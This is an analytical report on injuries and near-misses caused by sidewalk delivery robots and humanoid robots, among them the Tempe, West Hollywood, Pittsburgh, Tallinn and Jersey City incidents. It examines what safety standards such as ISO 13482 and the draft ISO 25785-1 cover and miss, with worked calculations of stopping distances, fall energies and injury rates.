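Some news stories went further than the police evidence. The Verge's *You might get offered promo codes if one of these delivery robots* (2024) and Carey (2026), in *Can You Believe It?*, both report that the robot hit Perez a second time while she was on the ground. Perez told the police only that it had tried to hit her again.

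A Starship representative asked the police for Perez's contact details, to offer insurance information and "promo codes". A year later, the company told 404 Media that the robot had touched a pedestrian "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle" (*Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, 2024). That explanation fits the robot's first reversal, but the second one injured Perez. Both accounts could be true if the robot's software detected a car that wasn't there. When 404 Media asked about the discrepancy, Starship declined to discuss details.

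The robot's recordings might explain the second reversal. Starship told the police that footage would be available about 24 hours after the robots returned to their dock, and Van Buhler promised a supplementary report once it arrived. The case file that the police released in July 2026 contains no supplementary report. The security camera videos did not become public either. Koebler requested them under Arizona's public records law, but the request ended with "No Responsive Documents" (*Starship delivery robot reports*).

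Perez has sued Starship and an unnamed remote operator for strict product liability and negligence, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). Arizona requires the company to have an agent who actively monitors the robot and can take control of it. The complaint alleges that this agent either failed to intervene or steered the robot into Perez. Carey reports that Starship's defence blames Perez's own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party. Both sides' claims are allegations, but the two videos make it hard to dispute that the robot reversed into her.

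An ordinary rear sensor with a range of half a metre should have been enough to prevent this collision, provided it triggered a protective stop whether software or a remote operator was driving. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a robot reversing at 0.5 m/s can stop within 0.19 m. The company's point about low speed is a weak defence, since even a slow knock to the lower leg can make a 73-year-old fall.

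ISO 13482 treats collisions in any direction as a hazard, so a designer who followed it properly would protect the rear as well as the front. A certified robot should not have hit Perez, but a certification test could easily miss the fault. An examiner might stand a dummy behind a parked robot and tell it to reverse, whereas Perez walked into the space behind the robot while it was driving away from her. A careful pedestrian would wait for a robot to pass and then cross behind it, so a reversing test should include this situation.

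### The mobility scooter in West Hollywood

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter when he met a delivery robot run by Serve Robotics and filmed it on his phone. *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (The Star, 2025) describes the video as showing the robot repeatedly swerving into his path and then braking suddenly, so that the scooter runs into it. Chaney said his scooter had been malfunctioning since.

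Serve largely accepted this. Its software tries to predict where pedestrians are going so that the robot can give way, but Serve said the software had instead caused the robot to get in Chaney's way. The robot then came to a full stop, which Serve called its "fail-safe state", because it sensed a pedestrian close by. Chaney was accelerating to get around it when it stopped.

In KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney says that the robot backed into him after his scooter hit it. Serve denies this, according to Soap Central, and the allegation remains unresolved. KABC reports that the robot repeatedly hit him, which goes beyond what he described. Online commenters accused him of staging the collision, but Serve pointed to its own software in its explanation.

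The sudden stop was dangerous because Chaney was so close behind. Suppose a robot and a scooter are both moving at 1.5 m/s and brake equally hard, but the rider needs one second to react. The scooter travels 1.5 m before it starts braking, so the rider must be at least that far behind to avoid a collision. Someone trying to overtake on a sidewalk will often be closer. Drivers have the same problem, but brake lights warn them and they are used to keeping their distance. Chaney also walks short distances on crutches, and he said he would have fallen if he had been on them that day.

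A requirement to leave a clear path for people behind or alongside the robot should have prevented this incident, but ISO 13482 has no such requirement. Every safety function worked, as the sensors detected a person nearby and the robot stopped. A certified robot could therefore have behaved in the same way, and an examiner who tested only the protective stop would have passed this one.

Serve Robotics' *Accessibility* goes further than the standard, saying that the company's robots can identify wheelchairs and other mobility aids and will give way to them, leaving the sidewalk if necessary. An outsider could test this by sending volunteers on mobility scooters past a robot on a narrow sidewalk and recording how often they have to brake or steer around it.

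### When stopping is the hazard

A protective stop is the standard safe response partly because it is easy to make reliable. Designers can build brakes that lock when the power fails, so even a broken machine stops. But a robot stopped on a sidewalk may or may not be safe, depending on where it stands.

Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, wrote in CityLab (2019) that a Starship robot blocked her way as she crossed a four-lane street in Pittsburgh. The robot sat motionless on the curb cut, the short ramp from the road up to the sidewalk, and stayed there as the walk signal ended. She was still in the road when the traffic light turned green. She escaped by driving her wheelchair up the curb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway.

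The robot hadn't touched Ackerman, and it may not have been faulty. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* reports that the robots apparently waited on the ramp to cross the street. The ramp is a sensible place for a small wheeled robot to wait, but it is also the only place where a wheelchair user can get off the road. The Spoon reports that another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, said a Starship robot had blocked her on a sidewalk earlier the same month. The University of Pittsburgh and Starship briefly paused the service after Ackerman's complaint.

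US accessibility rules allow a curb ramp as narrow as 36 inches (91 cm). *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the Starship robot's dimensions as roughly 55 by 57 by 68 cm. A robot in the middle of the narrowest permitted ramp leaves about 18 cm on either side, and one at the very edge leaves about 36 cm, roughly half the width of a typical wheelchair.

A robot that stops can also confuse people and animals that expect it to move out of the way. Girma (2020) describes a robot that stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose and stayed there, although she had hoped it would recognise a pedestrian and roll away. The dog, whose training had not covered robots, eventually sat down.

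Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021), in *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas*, describe robots that stop suddenly and catch people behind them, as in West Hollywood, and robots that find no free path and become obstacles, as in Pittsburgh. They suggest that in a dense crowd, gently pushing someone ahead may be less dangerous than stopping and risking a pile-up. That could be right for a padded robot moving at the crowd's pace, but it is a poor rule for a hard-fronted robot that can't tell a healthy adult from someone on crutches.

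A better rule for most sidewalks would make the safe response depend on where the robot is. The maker could mark ramps, crossings and narrow gaps as places where the robot must not wait, and have it wait a metre or two to the side until it can cross without stopping. If it has to stop on a ramp, it should move off as soon as someone needs the ramp.

Moving off the ramp is much harder to make reliable than stopping. It needs power, a correct position estimate and sensors that work in every direction, and the robot could reverse into somebody, as the Tempe robot did. The designer could rate "clear the ramp" as a safety function under ISO 13849-1. With a wheelchair user in live traffic, the severity would be S2, so the required performance level would be at least PL c. A maker would struggle to show that a function that depends on the robot's navigation software meets even that level.

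The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has clauses on stopping functions and braking, but no heading about moving out of a person's way. The closest is "Moving robot in emergency situations", a clause less than a page long. If it covers people moving a stuck robot by hand, it could help in a case like the one in Pittsburgh, provided a bystander can release the brakes and knows how.

Industry practice doesn't fill the gap. Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt that they had to compete with robots for space. They also interviewed eight robotics practitioners, who said that accessibility problems often arise because companies deal with them only after something has gone wrong. The law can make this worse. *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) points out that model legislation promoted by Amazon and FedEx gives delivery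 robots the legal status of pedestrians. This gives a robot a right to be on the ramp, but a human pedestrian with the same right would usually step aside.

### How many people have robots injured?

Nobody outside the companies can say how many people sidewalk robots have injured. The United States does not appear to have a national register of these injuries. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center, which advises on walking and cycling in New Jersey, lists "inconsistent incident reporting" among the gaps in how governments oversee the robots. Counts therefore come from police reports, lawsuits, news stories and viral videos, each of which misses cases.

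The Tempe collision shows how easily a case can be missed. The police filed it under "Injured/Ill Person", so a search of their incident codes for robot collisions would not have found it. It became widely known only when 404 Media obtained the report a year later. In the volunteer-run AI Incident Database, *Unnamed Arizona State University employee* dates the incident to 19 September 2024, the day 404 Media published its story, so a count by year would put it in the wrong year. The database links 27 news reports to the K5 incident and only two to Tempe, although Perez appears to have had the worse injuries.

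Property damage also comes to light haphazardly. Two delivery robots from different companies hit bus shelters in Chicago within two days of each other, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, and videos of the crashes went viral. The Verge reports that a woman could not get video from Starship in 2020 after one of its robots did $2,600 of damage to her car.

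Calculating an injury rate also requires knowing how far the robots have driven, and that figure usually comes from the company too. Knightscope claimed in 2016 that its K5 robots had driven over 25,000 miles and operated for over 35,000 hours without any earlier reported incidents. That averages about 0.7 mph, so the hours probably include time spent standing still. If the boy in Palo Alto was the only person injured, the rate was one injury in 25,000 miles, but with only one event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 4,500 miles to one in a million. Teng also said that a security guard had told her a K5 had hurt another child days earlier, which would mean the company's count was too low.

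Starship's early figures are even weaker evidence. Farber reported that its robots had covered 5,000 miles and met more than 400,000 people with no reported accidents. With no accidents in 5,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700 miles (the 95% confidence limit), which is 15 times the K5's apparent rate.

By 2024 Starship claimed more than six million deliveries, enough to measure a low injury rate if the count of injuries is complete. If the Tempe injury were the only one, the rate would be about one in six million deliveries. If there were 50 injuries and only that one became public, the rate would be about one in 120,000. Starship may know which figure is closer, but outsiders cannot check.

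Some companies don't publish the size of their fleets in a given city. Serve deployed its 1,000th robot in October 2025 but would not say how many it had in Miami, according to Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’*. Serve reviews incidents internally and may use logs, video and accounts from the people involved, but its published commitments don't include releasing the results.

Even a complete injury count would leave out Ackerman, who got off the road without a recorded injury. In a useful register, companies would report every contact with a person, every complaint about a blocked ramp or crossing, and the distance their robots drive on public sidewalks. Blocked ramps would probably be the most underreported, because the robot often won't detect that it has blocked someone.

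## The Tallinn red-light crash and the Jersey City bicycle crash

The robots in Palo Alto, Tempe and West Hollywood were close beside the people they hurt, but in 2026 two delivery robots caused injuries by driving into a road at the wrong moment. One crossed on red in front of a city bus in Tallinn, Estonia, and up to nine passengers were hurt when the driver braked. The other pulled out in front of a cyclist in Jersey City, New Jersey.

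### The bus in Tallinn

The crash happened at about 6 pm on Monday 26 October 2026, at the crossing of Luise and Tehnika streets. According to Tallinn Transport (TLT), the municipal bus company, a robot coming from Tehnika Street entered the crosswalk against a red light, the driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell (Daily Baltic, *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers*, 2026). The bus still hit the robot and, according to BRF's *Estland*, flung it across the road. Kaper (2026) reports in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* that a camera on the bus recorded the impact.

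Starship Technologies developed the robot. Kaper says it belongs to Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company. *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents, lists Starship as the operator. Both may be right, but someone has to determine which company had a driver's duties that evening. The register classes the injuries as minor.

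According to *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse* (Tähismaa, 2026), TLT stressed that the driver and other road users had seen the robot coming. The driver most likely had to brake so hard because they expected the robot to wait at the red light, as most pedestrians do, and reacted only when it kept going. Bus drivers can't brake for everyone who approaches a crossing on red, because their buses would hardly move.

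### Did the robot leave the scene?

The robot left before the police arrived, according to *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026), a report for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a TLT official who told ERR, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way." TLT added that a participant in an accident who leaves without meeting the legal obligations may be committing an offence.

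Starship denies that the robot fled. According to The Machine Record, the company said telemetry showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road, where it stayed for several minutes. IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a Chinese summary of Kaper's story, gives a slightly different order of events, in which Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, says that the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes and then contacted the support team, which got it off the road.

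The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. If the robot waited ten minutes and then drove off, it would still have left before the police came, and Starship does not appear to have claimed that it waited for them. Wilkins writes that the robot reportedly continued on its delivery route, which would be harder to reconcile with Starship's account.

Andrei Novikov, a TLT board member, told ERR's Russian-language channel that the police would have to establish what happened and why the robot drove away. No police findings appear to be public, and in late November The Machine Record still had no regulator or court document on the case. The bus video, held by TLT, and the robot's telemetry, held by Starship, should settle most of the dispute. Each company has reason to worry about claims from the passengers.

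### Starship's explanation

Aaviksoo blamed the dim evening light, an illuminated advertisement behind the traffic light, and the way the signals lined up from the robot's position. The Machine Record identifies the signals as the pedestrian and vehicle signals. Confusing the two is dangerous because a vehicle signal can be green while the pedestrian signal beside it is red.

IT之家 also reports that Aaviksoo said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly and that Starship would fix it. A self-check might have caught a failed part, but performance levels don't cover a working camera picking out the wrong lamp. The remark reached IT之家 second-hand and in translation, so "did not work properly" may just mean "misread the light". The other three factors all suggest a misreading.

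"There are many lessons to be learned, but exceptional situations do occur," Aaviksoo said. The situation does not seem exceptional. The clocks had gone back the day before, and the sun had set at about 4:45 pm. At 6 pm on the previous Friday there would still have been some twilight at the crossing, but from that Monday until March, Tallinn's evening rush hour would be dark. Lit advertisements are common in any city. The precise combination of lamp, advertisement and camera angle may have been rare, but it was there every evening for any robot that took that route.

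Starship routed its robots around the junction while it investigated. This was a sensible first step, but it only helps at that junction. If aligned signals caused the error, the robots could repeat it wherever signals line up in the same way.

### Harm through someone else's brakes

The robot didn't touch any of the passengers who fell and were injured, so no force limit would have protected them. Better detection of people wouldn't have helped either, because nobody was in the robot's way.

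The braking caused the injuries. A bus braking hard, at 5 m/s², slows at about half the acceleration of gravity. To a standing passenger, this feels as if the floor had tipped forward by 27 degrees, and someone with both hands full will probably fall.

The driver had perhaps a second to decide, and a low shape on a dark crosswalk could have been a child. Hitting the robot without braking might have left the passengers unhurt, but bus drivers should not learn to run over small moving objects. The maker therefore has to treat hard braking as a foreseeable result of its robot driving into the road on red.

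ISO 12100 allows for this because it defines harm as injury to anyone. But a designer who lists hazards starting from the robot's own parts (its mass, wheels, lid and battery) will probably overlook a passenger on a passing bus.

If the designer does make "stay on the kerb at red" a safety function, its required performance level is d or e, depending on how often the robot crosses in front of traffic. The severity is S2 because a fall in a bus can break a hip, and avoidance is P2 because a passenger can't see the robot coming or avoid the fall. The same robot looks nearly harmless if judged by its own kinetic energy. The robot also usually relies on a learned component to read the traffic light, and that component's reliability is much harder to prove than a scanner's.

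### The cyclist in Jersey City

News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026) reported the Jersey City crash on 11 May 2026. Conor Shannon was riding a bicycle when a robot made by Avride drove into the street. Shannon broke a shoulder, injured his head and apparently lost consciousness. The only independent witness in the report, Sarah Ahern, said the robot pulled directly into his path.

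Shannon hired the lawyer Adam Lederman to sue Avride and Uber. Avride's robots deliver Uber Eats orders elsewhere in the United States. Lederman mainly argues that the companies are testing unfinished machines on residents who never agreed to it. He also said this may be the first reported case of a delivery robot seriously injuring someone. That depends on what counts as serious, and nobody can check it without a national register.

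Avride declined to discuss the crash because of the legal dispute, but said that its fleet "is programmed to operate in strict accordance with traffic laws". This statement describes how the software is supposed to behave, and Starship's robot in Tallinn was presumably also programmed to stop at red lights. News 12 reports no response from Uber.

News 12 wrote in its headline that Shannon "sues", but two months later Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reported only that a New Jersey man planned to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company over a bicycle crash. No later filing, ruling or settlement appears to be public.

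Unlike the Tallinn passengers, Shannon did hit the robot, but a slower robot would have hurt him about as badly. A rider and bicycle weighing 85 kg together have about 1,300 joules of kinetic energy at 20 km/h, more than 30 times as much as a 35 kg robot at 1.5 m/s.

A protective stop would not have saved him either. A cyclist at 20 km/h covers 5.6 m per second, so a robot that detects one 5 m away has less than a second to stop. Even if it stops in time, it is standing in the cyclist's lane. A robot that needs about 7 seconds to cross a 10 m street must check before it leaves the kerb that no bicycle is within about 37 m. For a bus at 40 km/h, the distance is about 74 m.

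### What a certifier could have found beforehand

The cheapest method is to list scenarios and test the robot against them. Any list would include the robot entering the road on a red light and a cyclist approaching from the side, which a tester can stage with a foam dummy on a moving bicycle. The cyclist test might well have exposed the Jersey City fault, and it would have taken a few days on a test track.

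The Tallinn error is harder to test for, because it seems to have needed a particular combination of conditions. Five kinds of light, four signal layouts and four backgrounds make 80 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the robot misreads fewer than one signal in 1,000 in each of them, a tester needs 240,000 faultless readings in total. Nobody would do that on the street, but a computer can process that many recorded images overnight. Collecting the images accounts for most of the cost, and the test would still miss this error if the listed conditions did not include a lit advertisement.

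Accidents are a good source of entries. In April 2020 a delivery robot in Tallinn hit the wheel of a turning bus, according to Daily Baltic, and nobody was hurt. OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) records a bus shelter crash in Valence as well as those in Chicago. In January a train destroyed a robot that had got stuck on railway tracks in Florida, according to News 12. No injuries were reported, but a train that brakes hard for a robot can throw its passengers about, as the Tallinn bus did.

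A second method is to test at the junction itself. The robot can stand at the kerb without crossing while a tester compares each of its readings with the real signal. If it misread the Tallinn light one time in 20 after dark, 60 readings would have had a 95% chance of catching at least one error. With a 90-second signal cycle, that takes an hour and a half. If the rate was one in 1,000, the same chance of catching an error takes 75 hours, which is a long time for one junction in a city with hundreds. The result also stops being valid whenever somebody changes the lamps or puts up a new advertisement.

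The time of year when images are collected also matters. Avride was mapping a two-mile radius in Arlington, Virginia, in late April (Egitto, 2026, *Self-driving delivery robots begin exploring the sidewalks of Arlington*). Seven weeks later, its robots were delivering meals from 10 am to 10 pm (Egitto, 2026, *Self-driving robots start delivering Uber Eats orders in Arlington today*). Those hours include about an hour and a half of darkness in mid-June and more than five hours in December. Images from the mapping weeks would contain very few dark rush hours, however carefully Avride worked.

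The third option is to have a person approve each crossing remotely. Someone looking at the video would probably have noticed the red light in Tallinn, though glare might have fooled them as well. In Jersey City, the outcome would have depended on whether the cameras could see far enough up the street, past any parked vans.

Suppose one operator approves every crossing for 20 robots, each robot crosses six roads an hour, and each crossing takes 30 seconds of attention. The operator is then busy for the full 60 minutes, and robots queue whenever two reach a kerb together. Ten robots per operator is more realistic, half the number that one operator now oversees in Gangnam. But an operator who approves 60 harmless crossings an hour will start to approve them without looking. Remote supervision suits vehicles with fixed routes better, because staff can get to know every junction. Tampere in Finland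 planned to run remotely monitored buses without a safety driver from 24 June 2026, on what City of Tampere's *Driverless robot bus* (2026) describes as a single connecting line.

Finally, a certifier can restrict routes, as the Korean examiners did when they barred Hyundai's MobED Pro from crosswalks. A ban on crossing bus routes after dark would have prevented the Tallinn crash even if no one had known about the advertisement. The maker could write the ban into the operational design domain called for in the IEC draft, but it would cut off many customers in a Nordic winter, when it is always dark by dinner time. The equivalent for Jersey City would be to keep robots off streets with cyclists, which rules out most of the places where people order food.

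As a simpler protection, the robot itself should not leave the kerb while an approaching vehicle or bicycle could reach the crossing before the robot is across, whatever colour it detects the light to be. Detecting a moving bus with radar is much easier than reading a small lamp in front of a lit advertisement, and a tester can check the robot's response with a handful of vehicles. This rule would probably have prevented the Tallinn crash, and the Jersey City crash too if the robot had a clear view. However, cars slowing for a red light are also approaching, so the robot would sometimes have to wait until they had stopped, and might miss its turn.

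### What a robot should do after a collision

According to Ahern, a passer-by, the robot in Jersey City was quick to "turn and finish its delivery" while an unconscious cyclist lay in the road. She blocked it with her leg and took photographs before it drove on. The robot's software should have kept it at the scene without her help.

The law has long required this of drivers, but those duties assume a person on the spot. A robot can't give first aid or direct traffic around the victim. It can do simpler things, and a standard could require them:

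1. Stop. If the robot is in traffic, it moves to the nearest safe place within sight of the crash.
2. Alert a remote operator, who looks at the video, talks to people through a loudspeaker and calls an ambulance if necessary.
3. Stay until a person releases it. If the police are coming, that means the police.
4. Save the recordings from before and after the crash, and give the police a copy.

Starship's robot would have complied with these rules when it got off the road in Tallinn but broken them when it left after ten minutes. A fixed waiting time is a poor rule, since the police may take an hour to reach a crash with minor injuries.

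The restart interlock in the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 could cover part of this, but it doesn't prompt anyone to call an ambulance. The full sequence is one of the few behaviours in these cases that an examiner could test thoroughly in an afternoon, by knocking the robot with a padded trolley and observing its response.

False alarms are the main drawback. People kick these robots, and shopping trolleys bump into them. If each robot in a fleet of 100 takes one knock a day and the operator needs two minutes to check each video, the checks take a little over three hours a day.

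A trigger based on impact would still miss some of the harm. If the Tallinn driver had stopped a metre short, the passengers would still have fallen, but the robot would have detected no collision and carried on to its customer. Radar could flag vehicles that brake hard nearby for the operator to check. A large phone number on the robot's side would also help, because the people on the bus knew at once that something was wrong and could have called.

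Companies would probably resist the duty to hand over recordings more than any other. In Tempe, the robot's footage never appeared in the police file, and in Tallinn, Starship's denial relies on telemetry that Starship itself holds.

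## Humanoid robots that fall when switched off

A wheeled delivery robot can stand still when something goes wrong, but a two-legged humanoid falls if someone switches it off. The humanoid is dynamically stable, meaning that it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance.

Few people have encountered a humanoid robot yet. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) at about 7,000, out of almost 250,000 professional service robots in total. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are probably higher. The federation lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use. Sipes (2026), in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, points out that users currently bear the risk of injury and damage from falls.

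### Why cutting the power fails

A machine can stand without power if its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area of floor enclosed by its points of contact. A four-wheeled robot's support polygon is nearly as large as the robot and never changes. A humanoid's covers only its two soles and the space between them, and shrinks to one sole when the robot lifts a foot to walk. For much of each stride the humanoid's centre of mass is outside the polygon, so it is in effect falling until the next foot lands.

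If a humanoid robot's motors lose power in mid-stride, its knees fold. Locking the joints with brakes is a normal safe state for an arm bolted to the floor, but it can leave a walking robot rigid on one foot, where it can topple. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, concludes that designers must assume a locked pose is unstable.

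An emergency stop protects people less well if it makes the robot fall. Someone who presses a button on the robot's body to protect a colleague is standing within reach of the fall, and the colleague probably is too. The American company Agility Robotics had a similar problem with its warehouse humanoid, Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, engineers added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit then fell whenever it lost contact with that controller.

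### The fall in numbers

If a humanoid 1.7 m tall and weighing 70 kg, with its mass spread evenly, falls flat without bending, its centre of mass drops 0.85 m. The fall releases 70 × 9.81 × 0.85 = 584 joules, about 15 times the kinetic energy of a 35 kg delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s. The average model in the IEEE study is slightly smaller, at 163 cm and 66 kg.

As the robot topples, all of its potential energy, mgL/2, goes into rotation about its feet. Setting this equal to ½ × (mL²/3) × ω², where m is the robot's mass, L its height and ω its rate of rotation, shows that the top of the head hits the ground at √(3gL). For a robot 1.7 m tall, that is 7.1 m/s. A brick dropped from the same height lands at 5.8 m/s.

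A robot leaning 5 degrees takes about 1.2 seconds to fall. If the joints go limp and the legs fold at once, it drops almost straight down in about 0.4 seconds and lands closer to its feet. Most real falls will be between these two cases.

When it falls, the robot can hit anything within 1.7 m, an area of about 9 m² that includes both edges of a 2 m sidewalk. In a crowd of two people per square metre, about 18 people would be in that area, and the robot would land on one or two of them.

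The falling robot would hit the head of a 1.05 m tall child standing a metre away after about one second, at just over 3 m/s. The fastest impact in the Swiss crash tests was at about that speed and carried an estimated 14% risk of serious head injury. The robot would then land on the child. Its weight alone is about 690 newtons, while the factory limit for clamping an adult's chest is 140 newtons.

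Prather and Keller found that nearly all current humanoids have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. A load in the arms adds energy to a fall. The latest Digit can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (23 kg), according to *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), and dropping that load from 1.2 m would add about 270 joules.

### Injuries near humanoids

The injuries reported so far came from moving limbs, not from falls. A video that spread in June 2026 shows a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, kicking a kindergarten boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Xinjiang. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy leaned in close during a martial arts show and the robot hit him with a spinning kick. He crouched in pain but reportedly had no serious injury.

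Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". That is probably true, because the routine contained a kick and the robot performed it whether or not somebody was in the way. A rope two or three metres from the robot, with someone watching it, would have been enough to prevent the accident.

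Lim gives the G1's kicking force as about 100 newtons. DGUV's limit for a brief impact on a worker's abdomen is 220 newtons, so this kick could have met the factory limit. Either Lim's figure is too low for a spinning kick or the factory limit is a poor guide to what hurts a small child, and quite possibly both are true.

In March, another G1 swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi and injured a child. Lim also mentions a robot that left its track at a sports event in China and ran into a spectator. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, describes a robot that hit a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw off a shower of sparks. Anyone trying to help it up would have faced an electrical hazard as well as a heavy machine.

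The lack of reported injuries from falls is weak evidence that falls are harmless, because hardly any full-size humanoids have spent time among the public. The G1 is only about 1.3 m tall, too short to count as full-size in the federation's figures, and Agility says every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the American firm Figure AI, sued the company for wrongful termination in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports that Gruendel says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Figure dismissed him in September, days after what his lawyers call his most direct and documented complaints.

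The suit also alleges that impact tests on the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). A malfunctioning robot also allegedly cut a gash three-quarters of an inch (19 mm) deep in a stainless-steel refrigerator door. Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance (Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls*).

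No test data or ruling appears to be public. The claimed force is plausible but not unusual, since many industrial arms could break a skull and stand behind fences for that reason. It matters more whether anything reliably limited the F.02's speed when a person was near. If the refrigerator incident happened as alleged, it would be more worrying, because it suggests that a malfunction could produce a blow of that strength.

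### What the IEEE study group found

The IEEE group looked at how to classify humanoids, how to judge their stability and how people react to them. It declined to define a humanoid because a definition that requires two legs or a head would exclude robots with the same hazards, and one that accepts any human-like feature would include almost everything. The group suggests sorting all robots by physical capabilities, behaviour and use, mostly on scales that start at 0.

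One of its example scales grades what a robot does after a fault, a loss of power or an emergency stop:

| Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to every component at once |
| 1 | Applies brakes |
| 2 | Curls up to make itself smaller, whatever is around it |
| 3 | Senses its surroundings, then moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can |
| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a failure would not endanger anyone nearby |

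A scale like this would give a shopkeeper more information than the word "humanoid", but the group would grade each robot by the highest level it can reach. The lowest level would be more useful to a bystander. Under the group's method, a robot that sits down gracefully on a full battery but collapses when the battery connector fails would get a 3. The group does propose a sub-level, 3-1, for robots that keep enough power in their joints after the main supply fails.

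The group considers stability the main barrier to using humanoids near people. It found no published standard that explains how to measure the stability of a robot that balances actively. It suggests tests such as pushing the robot while it stands, having it carry a load over uneven ground, and knocking it over to see how it lands. It admits that nobody has shown that robots that do well in such tests will do well at work, and that there are far more combinations of task, floor and disturbance than anyone could test.

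Research won't quickly fill the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety, while fewer deal with standards.

For its work on human interaction, the group collected 50 survey responses from experts and laypeople and drew on 12 interviews. Nearly all the survey respondents thought that a robot's appearance affects how people communicate with it. The most common view was that a human shape makes people overestimate what the robot can sense and understand, and how safe it is to stand near. The sample is small and records opinions rather than behavior, but the finding is consistent with the case of the boy in Xinjiang, who may well have expected a robot with a head to notice him.

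### ISO 25785-1 and its scope

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots, which include humanoids that fall when switched off. Agility proposed it, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. According to the proposal, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites.

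Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication in mid-2028 (Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*). Novanta, which supplies robot components, has people in the working group. By mid-2026, ISO had opened a committee draft to comments from the committee's members. The draft still needs a wider ISO vote and final approval, and ISO doesn't appear to have announced a later stage.

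A European version of ISO 25785-1 has been under way since January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), a record from Serbia's standards body. The EU could later make it a harmonised standard.

Novanta writes that the working group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This keeps the standard from going out of date as control software improves. It also risks repeating a fault that Prather and Keller find in existing robot standards, which leave the requirement to avoid instability open-ended and set no target for how reliably a robot must detect people. Unless the standard includes a test and a pass mark for an outcome such as "does not fall on anyone", each manufacturer will choose its own.

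ISO 25785-1 applies only at industrial sites that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover humanoids in open public spaces. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. Many humanoids still need remote operation, so the standard could exclude some of them even in factories.

### A humanoid in a shop, a street or a home

If a supermarket buys a humanoid robot to move crates, ISO 25785-1 would cover its use in the stockroom once ISO publishes the standard. The standard would not cover the same robot filling shelves among customers, although the robot is just as tall and heavy there and the customers have had no training.

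For places outside industry, the draft refers makers to standards such as ISO 13482. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 requires designers to minimise instability, including overturning and falling, but the stability tests it refers to are for wheelchairs. Prather and Keller note that the edition does not deal with robots that balance themselves or move their feet. The maker of a humanoid for the home can therefore claim conformity, but has to decide for itself what evidence about falls to provide. The 2024 draft revision of ISO 13482 has no separate clause for legged robots either.

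Nothing more specific applies on the street. The first part of ISO 4448, on robots in public areas, includes legged robots, but it is a technical report meant to help governments write rules, and a maker can't be certified against it. The IEC draft for delivery robots excludes those that unload themselves. At a show like the one in Xinjiang, the maker and the organiser would have to rely on the general method of ISO 12100, though in North America UL 3300 mentions entertainment robots.

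Agility itself expects shops and homes to need much more advanced technology and more evidence than factories, and does not claim that a factory standard will carry over to them. It also argues that companies whose robots strike people at demonstrations have not made safety a priority. Agility competes with those companies, but the record in 2026 supports its argument.

### Alternatives to switching off

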